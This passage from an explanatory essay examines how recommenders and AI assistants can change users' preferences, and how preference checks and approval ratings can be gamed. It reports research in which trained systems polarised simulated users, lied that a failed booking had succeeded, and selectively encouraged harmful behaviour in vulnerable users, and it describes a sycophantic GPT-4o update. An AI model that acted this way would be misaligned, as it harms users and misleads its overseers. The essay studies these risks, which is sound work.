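The theorem covers only changes that the user cannot reverse. It doesn't cover Bob, whose preferences change back if the system does nothing, though the same reasoning applies to him. The theorem also gives no general figure for how long the horizon has to be, which a designer would need to choose a safe horizon.

The remaining effect is that a longer horizon can remove harmful influence, because the system then counts the later losses. Clickbait is the standard example. It gets more clicks today, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, and they respond less well afterwards. Suppose the system earns 5 points for showing clickbait to a trusting user and 4 for showing them real news, but only 0 for clickbait and 1 for news once the user is disillusioned (these values are invented). With a horizon of one, the system shows clickbait. With a horizon of two, starting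 with clickbait earns at most 5 + 1 = 6, while starting with news and ending with clickbait earns 4 + 5 = 9. If the system makes a new two-step plan at every step, it always shows news.

Influence can become worthwhile as the horizon grows, then stop being worthwhile as it grows further. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, then 8, and so on, falling by 1 each time. With a horizon of five, influence earns 4 in total and doing nothing earns 5. With six, the totals are 10 and 6. Influence earns more at every horizon from six to 15, and less from 16 on. A developer who tested this system only at horizons of five and 20 would find no incentive to influence the user, and could wrongly conclude that there was none at ten.

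Changing the horizon to remove one kind of influence may introduce another. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tried longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could in principle reward the system for creating a habit of compulsive viewing, which takes many sessions to form.

A system's horizon is sometimes unclear. In 2016 YouTube's recommender picked each video separately, which looks like a horizon of one. But it picked the video with the longest predicted viewing time for the whole session, which depends on what the viewer does afterwards. Developers also retrain such a predictor on sessions that its own recommendations have shaped. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop matches a standard training method called policy improvement. Each round of retraining estimates the long-run results of the current policy, and choosing the video with the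 highest estimate gives a better policy. With accurate enough estimates, the loop ends at the same policy as planning over the whole session. Real recommenders meet this condition only roughly, because good estimates are hard to get, viewers and videos keep changing, and platforms filter and reorder the predictor's selections.

### A simulated recommender that polarised its users

Bob's example shows which policy is best, but not that a system would find it by trial and error. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023, first circulated in 2021) gave an early demonstration that a system can. The paper uses "user tampering" to mean a recommender manipulating a user's opinions through its suggestions to increase long-term engagement.

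The simulated recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one after another. Each comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each click earns the system 1 point. The only information the system has is how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user has clicked.

The five users in training ranged from strong left to strong right, with three hidden probabilities representing each user's political opinions. A "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. When the system shows a left-wing or right-wing user an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rises by a random factor, to a maximum of 75%. The rule does not affect the centrist user. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it on research showing that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation,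 and they stress that their version is greatly simplified.

Suppose each right-wing article multiplied the strong-left user's 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles by exactly 1.1 (an invented figure). If nothing changed the user, 30 left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. Showing seven right-wing articles first would get less than one click, but it would raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. Near the end of the session, showing seven right-wing articles would lose clicks, because too few articles would be left to make up the difference.

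Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the system with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Large platforms mostly use a version with neural networks. The researchers chose the basic version because it provably converges to the best policy, so it would find a tampering strategy if that were the best policy.

They then ran 10,000 sessions with each user. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of a session showing centrist and left-wing articles, which in effect identified the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although users clicked on few of them. By the second half the user had become more left-wing, and the system showed mainly left-wing articles. With right-wing users it did the reverse. The system followed the same three phases with users it had not been trained on,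 including an "extremely left" one.

The centrist user is a partial control, because no recommendation could change this user's opinions. The system simply followed this user's initial preferences. The researchers define a policy as exploiting tampering if, in some state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. A full control would require training in such a world. The experiment does not include this, but the phase of opposing articles is hard to explain unless the system was exploiting tampering.

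Kasirzadeh and Evans were also worried that the system tampered when it hardly needed to. They compared it with a crude rule that recommends articles at random for the first ten steps and then sticks with the source that has done best. This rule earned similar rewards, yet repeated training runs kept arriving at the tampering policy. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the crude rule also polarises users. It does so by accident, since about a third of its random articles come from the opposing side, and it then gets more reward as a result. Its score therefore doesn't measure how much reward a recommender could get without changing anyone.

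The demonstration is also very small. The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulated users, whose opinions never changed for any other reason. The result is good evidence that, where such an effect exists, a system can discover and use it through ordinary training, but it doesn't show how strongly real readers respond. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that it adds less to our understanding of how tampering would look on a real platform.

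One fix they consider is to model the user's preferences first and then reward the recommender for the engagement the model predicts, instead of for actual clicks. This would remove the reward for changing the user. But if a user became interested in politics on her own, the system would keep showing her very little of it, because its model of her would be out of date.

### From an incentive to a deployed system

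An incentive in a model does not show that any deployed system acts on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans build this distinction into their definitions. They call tampering "learnable" if recommendations can change the user's preferences in a way that raises the expected reward, which is necessary but not sufficient for a system to exploit tampering. In a follow-up simulation, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave recommenders rewards that deliberately encouraged them to manipulate simulated users' political beliefs. Sparr writes that the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation was happening at the time, or even that the methods then available made it possible.

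The DR-MDP examples are idealised too. Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions and the ways they change are known, and they chose reward values that seemed plausible. They say the examples prove only that each scoring rule can fail, and that it is still an open question whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

A deployed system will act on the incentive only if its actions can change users, changed users earn it more reward, and its training leads it to behavior that exploits this. Experiments with people give mixed results on the first condition. A month of personal conversations with ChatGPT seems to have made people noticeably more willing to confide in a chatbot, while eight weeks of covert political remarks hardly influenced anyone. If a system can influence users only slowly or weakly, the gain takes longer to outweigh the reward it gives up,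 and the strategy is harder to find by trial and error. The second condition depends on what the developer rewards. A system rewarded for time spent in conversation would gain from users who are more willing to confide in chatbots, but one rewarded for correct answers might gain nothing.

Carroll and colleagues note that some undesirable influence is already well documented, including clickbait and the tendency of language models to flatter their users, and they consider both consistent with their analysis. Neither is strong evidence that systems change people to get better responses later, because clickbait and flattery can earn a good response immediately from users as they are. The same doubt applies to some results with language models. Carroll (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on training a model to earn thumbs-up from users, describes manipulation that emerged in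 rare cases, but a model can earn a thumbs-up without changing what anyone wants.

Better evidence would be a system that accepts worse responses now and gets better ones later from a user it has changed, as the simulated recommender did in the second quarter of each session. But this pattern can also occur when a recommender gives up clicks to try unfamiliar material and learn what a user likes. To tell which is happening, a company could retrain its system on simulated users whose preferences the system cannot affect and compare the two policies, though the reliability of the test would depend on how realistic the simulated users were.

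Ordinary scoring rules can give a system an incentive to change its user, even when the developer cares only about the user's satisfaction. This incentive grows as developers train assistants to plan over weeks or months of work for the same person. The lack of proof that deployed systems change their users is therefore weak reassurance for someone deciding how to check an assistant.

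## How a check can be passed without serving the user

A preference check measures how closely the profile matches the user's preferences. The score rises by the same amount whether the profile changes to fit the preferences or the preferences change to fit the profile. Gaming a check means passing it by some means other than serving the user's preferences better, whether or not the system is trying to pass.

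### Two ways to raise agreement

In autumn the train traveller's weight on time is 0.55, but her assistant's profile still has it at 0.4. If a tester repeats the two questions and collects fresh answers from her, the assistant gets only the fast-train question right and fails the check.

The assistant will pass the next check if either the profile's weight on time rises above 0.5 or the user's own weight falls back below 0.5. Suppose the assistant mentions the price difference every time she looks at a fast train, and after two months her weight on time is 0.45.

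| | Profile's weight on time | User's weight on time | Questions matched | Cheap-train offer | Worth to her at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1 of 2 | Assistant accepts | −0.10 |
| Profile corrected | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2 of 2 | Assistant declines | 0 |
| User steered | 0.40 | 0.45 | 2 of 2 | Assistant accepts | −0.10 |

The last column uses the weight she would have had without the assistant's remarks. By that weight, the steered user loses exactly as much on each cheap train as she did when the assistant was failing the check. By her new weight, the same train is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so she has no complaint. Steering also required a smaller change in this example, since her weight had to fall by just over 0.05, whereas the profile's would have had to rise by just over 0.10.

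There is a general formula for this in research on predictions that influence what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, consider a company that is about to replace its current model φ with a new model θ. People behave differently depending on which model is in use, so write D(φ) for the data they produce under the old one and D(θ) for the data they produce under the new one. Risk(θ, D) is the average error of the new model on data D. The error after release is then

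Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

This equation is true by definition because two of the terms on the right cancel. The first term is the error on people as they are now, and reducing it is what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by people reacting to the new model, and making it negative is steering. In the train example, the error is the share of questions the assistant gets wrong, and θ includes both its remarks and its profile. Correcting the profile gives 0 + 0, and steering the user gives 1/2 − 1/2. Both total 0, and a check made after release measures only the total.

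This argument also applies to objectives other than prediction. *Performative Power* (2022) points out that the distinction between learning and steering applies to objectives in general, which would include ratings and sales.

### Influence before the first answers

An assistant can affect the result of the check before it has a profile of the user, because a conversation just before the onboarding questions can shift the answers that both the profile and the check are based on.

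This can happen without any intent to influence the user. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were told not to recommend anything, but participants' priorities still shifted for a few minutes. The advice participants wrote also kept words and ideas from their own conversations. Their opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their priorities shifted, so asking for those opinions would not have helped identify who was affected.

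Deliberate influence can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot was instructed to shift people's moral judgements. Five minutes of conversation changed those judgements for two weeks, although participants found the chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one. Two weeks could easily cover an assistant's whole onboarding period.

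### Influence between checks

Whether repeated checks undo an influence depends on how long the influence lasts. The traveller in the earlier example would rate a night train 3 out of 5, but she answers 3.45 because a displayed prediction of 4.5 moves her answer 30% of the way towards it.

If the pull is only momentary, repeated checks gradually remove the error. At the next check she sees the stored 3.45 and answers 3.14, and after that 3.04, so the profile approaches 3.

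But suppose the first prediction permanently changes her taste, so that her true rating of night trains becomes 3.45. The assistant stores 3.45, she gives the same answer next time, and every later check matches the profile. The profile is accurate and her answers are sincere, but her rating is 0.45 points higher than it would have been without the prediction, and none of the later checks can show this.

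Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that people produce while it is in use. They compare this to an echo chamber, because nothing in the data challenges the model. If people react weakly enough to the model and certain other mathematical conditions hold, repeated retraining always leads to a performatively stable model. A different model might do better after release, but data collected under the current model do not show this. Their basic framework also assumes that people's reactions depend only on the current model, so it covers a model's momentary influence on people but not lasting changes in them.

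Lock-in looks the same to the tester, because a user whose preferences the assistant has kept from changing will sincerely confirm them. Ordinary scoring rules can reward lock-in, and a default booking option could cause it even without a reward, so here too the assistant doesn't have to intend it.

The month-long ChatGPT trial is the best experimental evidence that ordinary use can change a preference that an assistant might store. The closest evidence that people then endorse such changes comes from a study of real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own, or to actions that went against their values. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases were rare,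 and the most common kind, involving false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

In one group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe conspiracy theories and other false stories that the assistant had confirmed. Most expressed continued belief and no regret. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Thumbs-up ratings were more common than average in conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. They were much less common when users had acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of these users said they regretted it. Low ratings therefore revealed only the changes that users regretted.

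These cases concern beliefs more than preferences, and the classifiers make mistakes. People who rate a conversation are not typical users, and someone may regret a conversation a month later without telling the assistant. Still, the pattern closely matches the model of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

A company that judges its assistant by its existing users may get results that don't carry over to everyone else, because those users have already reacted to the assistant. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how far such results carry over. In the paper's worst case, the existing users fulfil the system's predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

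### Winning approval

Instead of checking a user's preferences, many developers simply ask whether she liked the response. A system can earn her approval by serving her well, but also by flattering her or hiding its failures.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that training can readily teach a model to get good ratings without serving the user. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether they should travel.

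The doubts the assistant raises about booking are a small example of changing the user to suit the system. The assistant cannot deliver the ticket, so it gets a better rating if the user stops wanting one. When the researchers used a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

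Williams and colleagues then simulated therapy conversations in which only some users were vulnerable. Most users gave good ratings to sound advice, while a minority gave good ratings to encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while it behaved properly with everyone else. A tester who tried the model with 20 randomly chosen users would have a 67% chance of meeting no vulnerable user (0.98²⁰), and with 100 users the chance would still be 13%. Meeting one would not be enough to reveal the problem either, because vulnerable users approve of the encouragement. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

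The experiment provides little evidence about the model's intent. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user's well-being, though it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Williams and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies. Training on the ratings is enough to produce the behaviour, whether or not the model intends it. The study had no real users, and the model was far weaker than today's assistants. Most of the training covered only one or two turns of conversation, so it could reward quick approval but not a gradual change in a user's preferences.

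A milder version reached real users in spring 2025. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

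This episode shows that a system can pass a test of approval even though its developer later judges it to be worse for users. It does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI released several changes at once. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would not help with a user who has come to want the flattery.

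Kirk and colleagues later studied which qualities were associated with users' approval. For PRISM-X, they fine-tuned a small Llama model on participants' 2023 ratings. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and another adapted to each person. The same participants then compared these models blind with two that had no such training, and they preferred the fine-tuned ones. A language model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the researchers estimated how strongly each trait went with higher participant ratings on the 100-point scale, adjusting for reply length.

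| Trait | Change after fine-tuning (10-point scale) | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. The last column is a rough calculation from the published figures. The fine-tuned models' total advantage over the other two averaged about 7 points. Nobody intended to make the models more sycophantic. These correlations do not prove that any trait caused the higher ratings, but they suggest that participants rewarded the models partly for more useful answers and partly for flattery, and the rating alone does not separate the two.

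In one experiment, an assistant changed its users and won their approval in the same conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. If an assistant had predicted that its user would not want to apologise, such a conversation would therefore make the prediction more likely to be correct. The version that Cheng and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* reports similar effects on willingness to make amends across three experiments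 with 2,405 people.

### Questions chosen by the system under test

The traveller's weight on time determines the most she would pay to save an hour. At a weight of 0.4, that is £6.67, because 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.4 and money is in units of £10. At 0.55, it is £12.22. A stale profile at 0.4 therefore gives the wrong answer only when a question prices an hour between those two figures, as the cheap-train question does at £10. If the assistant asks only whether she would pay £5 or £20 to save an hour, the profile predicts her answers correctly (yes to £5, no to £20), and the assistant passes the check however many such questions it asks.

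*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems that learn their goal while already pursuing it. Its example is a child who will become whatever a parent recommends. A child who aims at banking gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker, while a child who aims at medicine gets only 1 for becoming a doctor. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the learner's actions change what it can expect to learn.

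Removing that bias is not enough. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin decides whether it plays white or black. It normally earns a point if its own side wins, but before the coin lands, the agent can swap the rule so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance that it ends up with a reward for a white victory is one half whether it swaps or not, so the process is not riggable. But the agent still gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A tester who checked only that the questions favoured neither answer on average could miss this kind of problem. Armstrong and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable if it meets a stronger condition, that what the system learns depends only on facts about the world that its actions cannot alter.

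Their agents pursue reward, but a check can contain poor questions even when the assistant doesn't pursue reward. A designer might build the check from the user's past bookings because they are already on file. According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), people mostly rate films they chose to watch, and they choose films they expect to like. An assistant's records could be even more lopsided, since the assistant made many of the choices. After six months of cheap trains, few past bookings could be used to test whether she now prefers fast ones.

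The evidence for this route comes from theory and some small simulations, and it does not show how often real assistants ask convenient questions. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, which would make a good result unreliable even if the tester chose the questions well.

### Users who misreport or click through

A check that relies on the user's answers can fail because people can misdescribe their preferences in good faith. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the instructions people wrote for an AI agent with choices they made. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as the written instructions did. Participants were also poor judges of which method worked better, and often picked the less accurate one. A user asked to approve a written summary of her preferences might therefore approve one that predicts her choices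 badly.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a similar gap in the original PRISM data. In that dataset, 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of a response mattered to them, then rated responses from 21 language models. People who valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong in it, but not to individual responses that scored higher on text-based measures of it. If a profile stores only the stated priority, the user can truthfully confirm it even though it does little to predict which reply she would like.

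Other users hardly read the question. Many PRISM-X participants agreed that their old description still fitted and then edited it, which may be a mild case of this. People seem to notice more when they have to do something than when they can just say yes.

Careless approval does more damage than response noise. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of users confirm whatever the assistant shows them. Then at least 30% of stale profiles pass, even if the check asks 20 questions three times each, because those users say yes every time.

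A user may also misreport her preferences on purpose, perhaps to finish quickly or to keep a permission she finds convenient. All of this can happen without the system causing it, though a system rewarded for confirmations could learn to ask for them when its user is busy.

### When the user is right to agree

An assistant can also change what its user wants by giving her good advice. Suppose it tells the traveller that the slow train has tables and reliable internet, so she could finish her work on board and be free when she gets home. She tries it, likes it, and her weight on time falls from 0.55 to 0.45. Most people would say the assistant helped her. The assistant that kept bringing up prices produced the same weight, the same two answers and the same score.

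A check should therefore not count every change in the user as gaming. If it did, it would fail the assistant that gave useful advice and favour one that never told its user anything new. Similarly, under Sharma and colleagues' definitions, a change in behaviour or a decision to defer to an assistant is not harmful in itself. Whether it is harmful depends on whether the person ends up with accurate beliefs, and with judgements and actions that fit their own values.

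Some cases are hard to judge even when all the facts are known. In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, a conceptual paper with no data, Yao (2026) imagines a user who has made a serious mistake at work and owes her manager a report by morning. She repeatedly tells her assistant that she is tired and doesn't want to write it. The assistant has learned from earlier conversations how much she needs the job, and it keeps offering easier ways to finish. She gives in, completes the report in half an hour, feels rather proud, and trusts the assistant more. Yao presents this as an assistant drifting away from what its user says while she feels better served. One could equally say that it acted on what she cared about and helped her keep her job.

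The user's approval afterwards doesn't show whether the assistant served her. A score reflects only her final preferences and the final profile, not how she came to have those preferences. Judging that requires knowing whether what the assistant told her was true, whether it pressured her, and what she would have wanted if it had said nothing.

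## Which of a user's changing preferences should set the standard

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this case to show that knowing what a user wants today may not settle what her assistant should do. A repeated check could record both wishes correctly, but the tester would still have to decide whether the assistant passes by ordering the food or by refusing.

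They also describe a harder version, in which the developer has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's satisfaction over time. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, so it soothes her, and she goes back to unhealthy food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, but the Alice who gave the original instruction would be horrified.

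### When no policy suits every self

Philosophers often describe a person whose preferences change as a series of selves, each with the preferences she has at one time. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best for every self the user might become, including selves that would exist only because of the assistant.

More exactly, let Θ contain every condition that the user could reach under some policy. For each condition θ, the reward function R_θ scores every step, even steps at which she is in some other condition. The expected total for a policy π is

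EU_θ(π) = E[R_θ(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + R_θ(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + …].

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher total. The situation is ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ.

A change in preferences does not always create ambiguity. If the train traveller's weight on time rose from 0.55 to 0.6, she would still decline the cheap train and take the fast one, so the same policy for both offers would suit her before and after. But when her weight rose from 0.4 in spring to 0.55 in autumn, her answer about the cheap train reversed. In every season, her spring reward function favours accepting that offer and her autumn one favours declining it.

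The definition classifies this case as ambiguous, but the assistant should obviously book autumn trips by her autumn preferences. The definition treats her case like Alice's because it allows autumn trips to be scored with the spring reward function.

### Preferences that lapse and preferences that last

A distinction in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) separates the two cases. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A person may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. Once the desire has gone, she can ignore it. The traveller's preference for cheap trains is probably like this. If asked in spring how to book her autumn trips, she would have said to go by whatever she wanted in autumn. A reward function that included this answer would remove the ambiguity.

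Other desires are for something to happen even if the person later stops wanting it. Parfit imagines that he has spent fifty years working to save Venice and paying into a fund to preserve it. Throughout those years he would have said that he wanted Venice saved even if he later stopped caring. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring. If a desire counts the same whenever a person has it, and strong desires count for more the longer they last, he may still have most reason to keep paying, even though he does not want to and never will again. Parfit thinks this result may embarrass anyone who holds this view.

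One reply is that a person can ignore a desire he lost by changing his mind about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this plausible, except in the minority of cases where we regard the change of mind as a corruption. But the same reasoning applies to future desires. Parfit quotes Thomas Nagel's example of someone who now values spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If that person thinks his future values are worthless, he could refuse to give them any weight now. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, also disputes Parfit's treatment of past desires, raising doubts about the argument that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about.

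Alice's instruction explicitly covered her later requests, so making one did not cancel it. On Parfit's account, whether the assistant can drop the instruction depends a lot on why she now wants fast food. If she has learned that her illness has nothing to do with her diet, or decided that the rule makes her miserable, she has changed her mind, so it can. She has not changed her mind if she is only hungry and walking past a burger bar.

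### Binding oneself in advance

The hungry Alice is a case of temptation. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) gives another. At 1 p.m., Pettigrew would most like to spend five minutes on social media, would next prefer not to log on, and would least like to spend thirty minutes there. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty minutes, and that afterwards he will again think five would have been best. If he has to rely on his own later choice, it is sensible not to log on. If he installs an app that cuts him off after five minutes, he gets the outcome he wanted, less the cost of the app.

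Alice's instruction turns her assistant into such an app. If she would be glad the next morning that it refused, the refusal matches her preferences both before and after the craving. Carroll and colleagues relate this to economist Thomas Schelling's work on rules that people set for themselves but often need someone else to enforce. An assistant could enforce such rules more reliably than a friend, as long as Alice cannot switch it off.

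The danger is that Alice's rule would still apply if she really changed her mind. Pettigrew makes this objection to resolute choice, the theory that a person should pick the plan she now thinks best and then follow it exactly. Under this theory, someone who adopted a plan for her whole life could never act on a new preference, and it is not clear why her past preferences should bind her so strictly.

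A delay would help in many ordinary cases. Alice could cancel her instruction at any time, but the cancellation would take effect the next day, when most cravings would have passed and she would still stand by a considered decision. The delay would not help if her assistant had soothed her for months, because she would ask for the same thing the next day.

### Five possible standards

Users give few instructions of this kind, so a designer needs a standard for the cases those instructions don't cover. Carroll and colleagues compare several standards, each of which handles at least one case well.

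*Preferences at onboarding* give the user some protection against later manipulation, at the cost of lock-in.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how an outdated profile could also slow changes in the user's own values. At each step, the profile moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's values. The assistant's influence moves her values a fraction α of the way towards the profile, and experience moves them a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that would suit her present circumstances. The full model also includes random changes and other people's influence.

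Leave those two out, and suppose that her circumstances change at a steady speed *v*. Once the gaps settle, the profile is *v*/λ behind the user, and the user is behind her circumstances by

(*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

If *w* is 0.1 and the assistant has no influence, she is 10*v* behind. If α is also 0.1, she is 20*v* behind when the profile moves a tenth of the way at each step, and 60*v* behind when it moves only a fiftieth. People in this model decide how much to use the assistant by how well its profile matches their values, so she would keep relying on it while both fell behind. This result depends on the model's assumption that there is a pull towards the profile, and gives no evidence of how strong that pull is.

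The simple argument for using *preferences at the moment of action* is that the present self is the one who has to live through the moment. This standard suits the traveller with the new job but fails in Bob's case, where a system gains by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

*Preferences at the end* means judging the whole interaction by the preferences the user has when it is over. This suits clickbait, which people enjoy at first and resent later. But it gives the assistant no reason to consider what the user wanted earlier. By this standard, Bob is worth converting even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob rates it at 100 and the natural Bob rates being left alone at 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this standard, since people rate a response after they have read it.

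*Preferences under natural evolution* reflect the traveller's new job but not the assistant's influence on her. They therefore also exclude any improvement the assistant might have brought about. This standard can still reward influence, because the natural preferences may favour it. If the assistant leaves Derek alone, he will keep wanting to be a poet, so under this standard the assistant should push him into a life he will dislike.

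A *privileged view* is one set of preferences that the designer treats as correct. It might be what the user would want if she were fully informed, impartial and calm, which is roughly how some philosophers describe an ideal observer. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with using a privileged view if the designer picks it well. But no real user is in that ideal state, so someone else has to decide what she would want if she were.

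Some versions of this idea are more modest. Keswani and colleagues suggest that an AI system should sometimes follow the choices a person made after weighing all the information and ignore those she made using a mental shortcut. *One-step hypothetical preferences* proposes asking a person short questions about situations she has not considered before. The questions are short to limit how much they change her values, but according to the post, her answers will probably still depend on wording and timing, and will sometimes contradict each other.

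### Bob and Diana

Another example from Carroll and colleagues suggests that no formula will pick the right standard. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can do nothing or nudge her to exercise, which would make her energetic. While she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she is energetic, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

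These numbers are the same as Bob's. The table gives the best policy under each standard over three or more steps. Bob starts as a conspiracy sceptic, Derek as a would-be poet and Diana as a tired woman. The table also includes two stricter ways of using current preferences. One forbids any departure from how preferences would naturally evolve, and the other looks only one step ahead.

| Standard | Bob | Derek | Diana |
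|---|---|---|---|
| Onboarding | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her on the couch |
| Moment of action | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| End | Convert him | Push him into poetry until the last step | Nudge her |
| Natural evolution | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her on the couch |
| Current preferences, no influence allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her on the couch |
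| Current preferences, one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her on the couch |

Many people would want the system to leave Bob and Derek alone and to nudge Diana. None of these standards does that, and no standard based only on the numbers could, because it would have to treat Bob and Diana alike. Someone who thinks nudging Diana is paternalistic can avoid this problem, but only by rejecting a trainer that many users would later be grateful for.

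A designer could use the preferences of the natural Bob and the energetic Diana as the standard. That choice relies on facts outside the model, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that people may learn more detailed reward functions that separate the two cases, but they doubt that the reward functions of a system working across all of someone's life could ever include every relevant fact.

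### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids choosing between selves. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every self the user might become rates it at least as highly as having no system at all:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ.

Doing nothing always meets this condition, so they also require the system to choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other passing policy is better for some self and at least as good for all the rest. They call the combined rule ParetoUD.

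In their example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant can encourage either career or leave Taylor undecided. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, stuck | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor, as a cook | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Taylor, as a teacher | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The situation is ambiguous because the cook and the teacher disagree about what is best. But all three selves rate both careers above staying stuck, so ParetoUD allows the assistant to encourage cooking or teaching, but not to do nothing. It does not determine which career to encourage. It also doesn't require comparing one self's ratings with another's, so it works even if an 8 from the cook and an 8 from the teacher mean different things.

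Now suppose that the cook and the teacher each come to despise the other's career and rate it at −10. Each vetoes the other's career. Tossing a coin does not help, because each then expects (8 − 10)/2 = −1, and changing the odds raises one's expected rating only by lowering the other's. The assistant has to leave Taylor stuck, even though the only Taylor who exists so far thinks that is the worst outcome.

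The Taylor who would become a teacher can veto cooking, even though the Taylor who becomes a cook may never teach. A system also faces more vetoes the more selves it could bring about. For example, an assistant persuasive enough to turn its user into a fanatic would need the fanatic's approval for everything it did.

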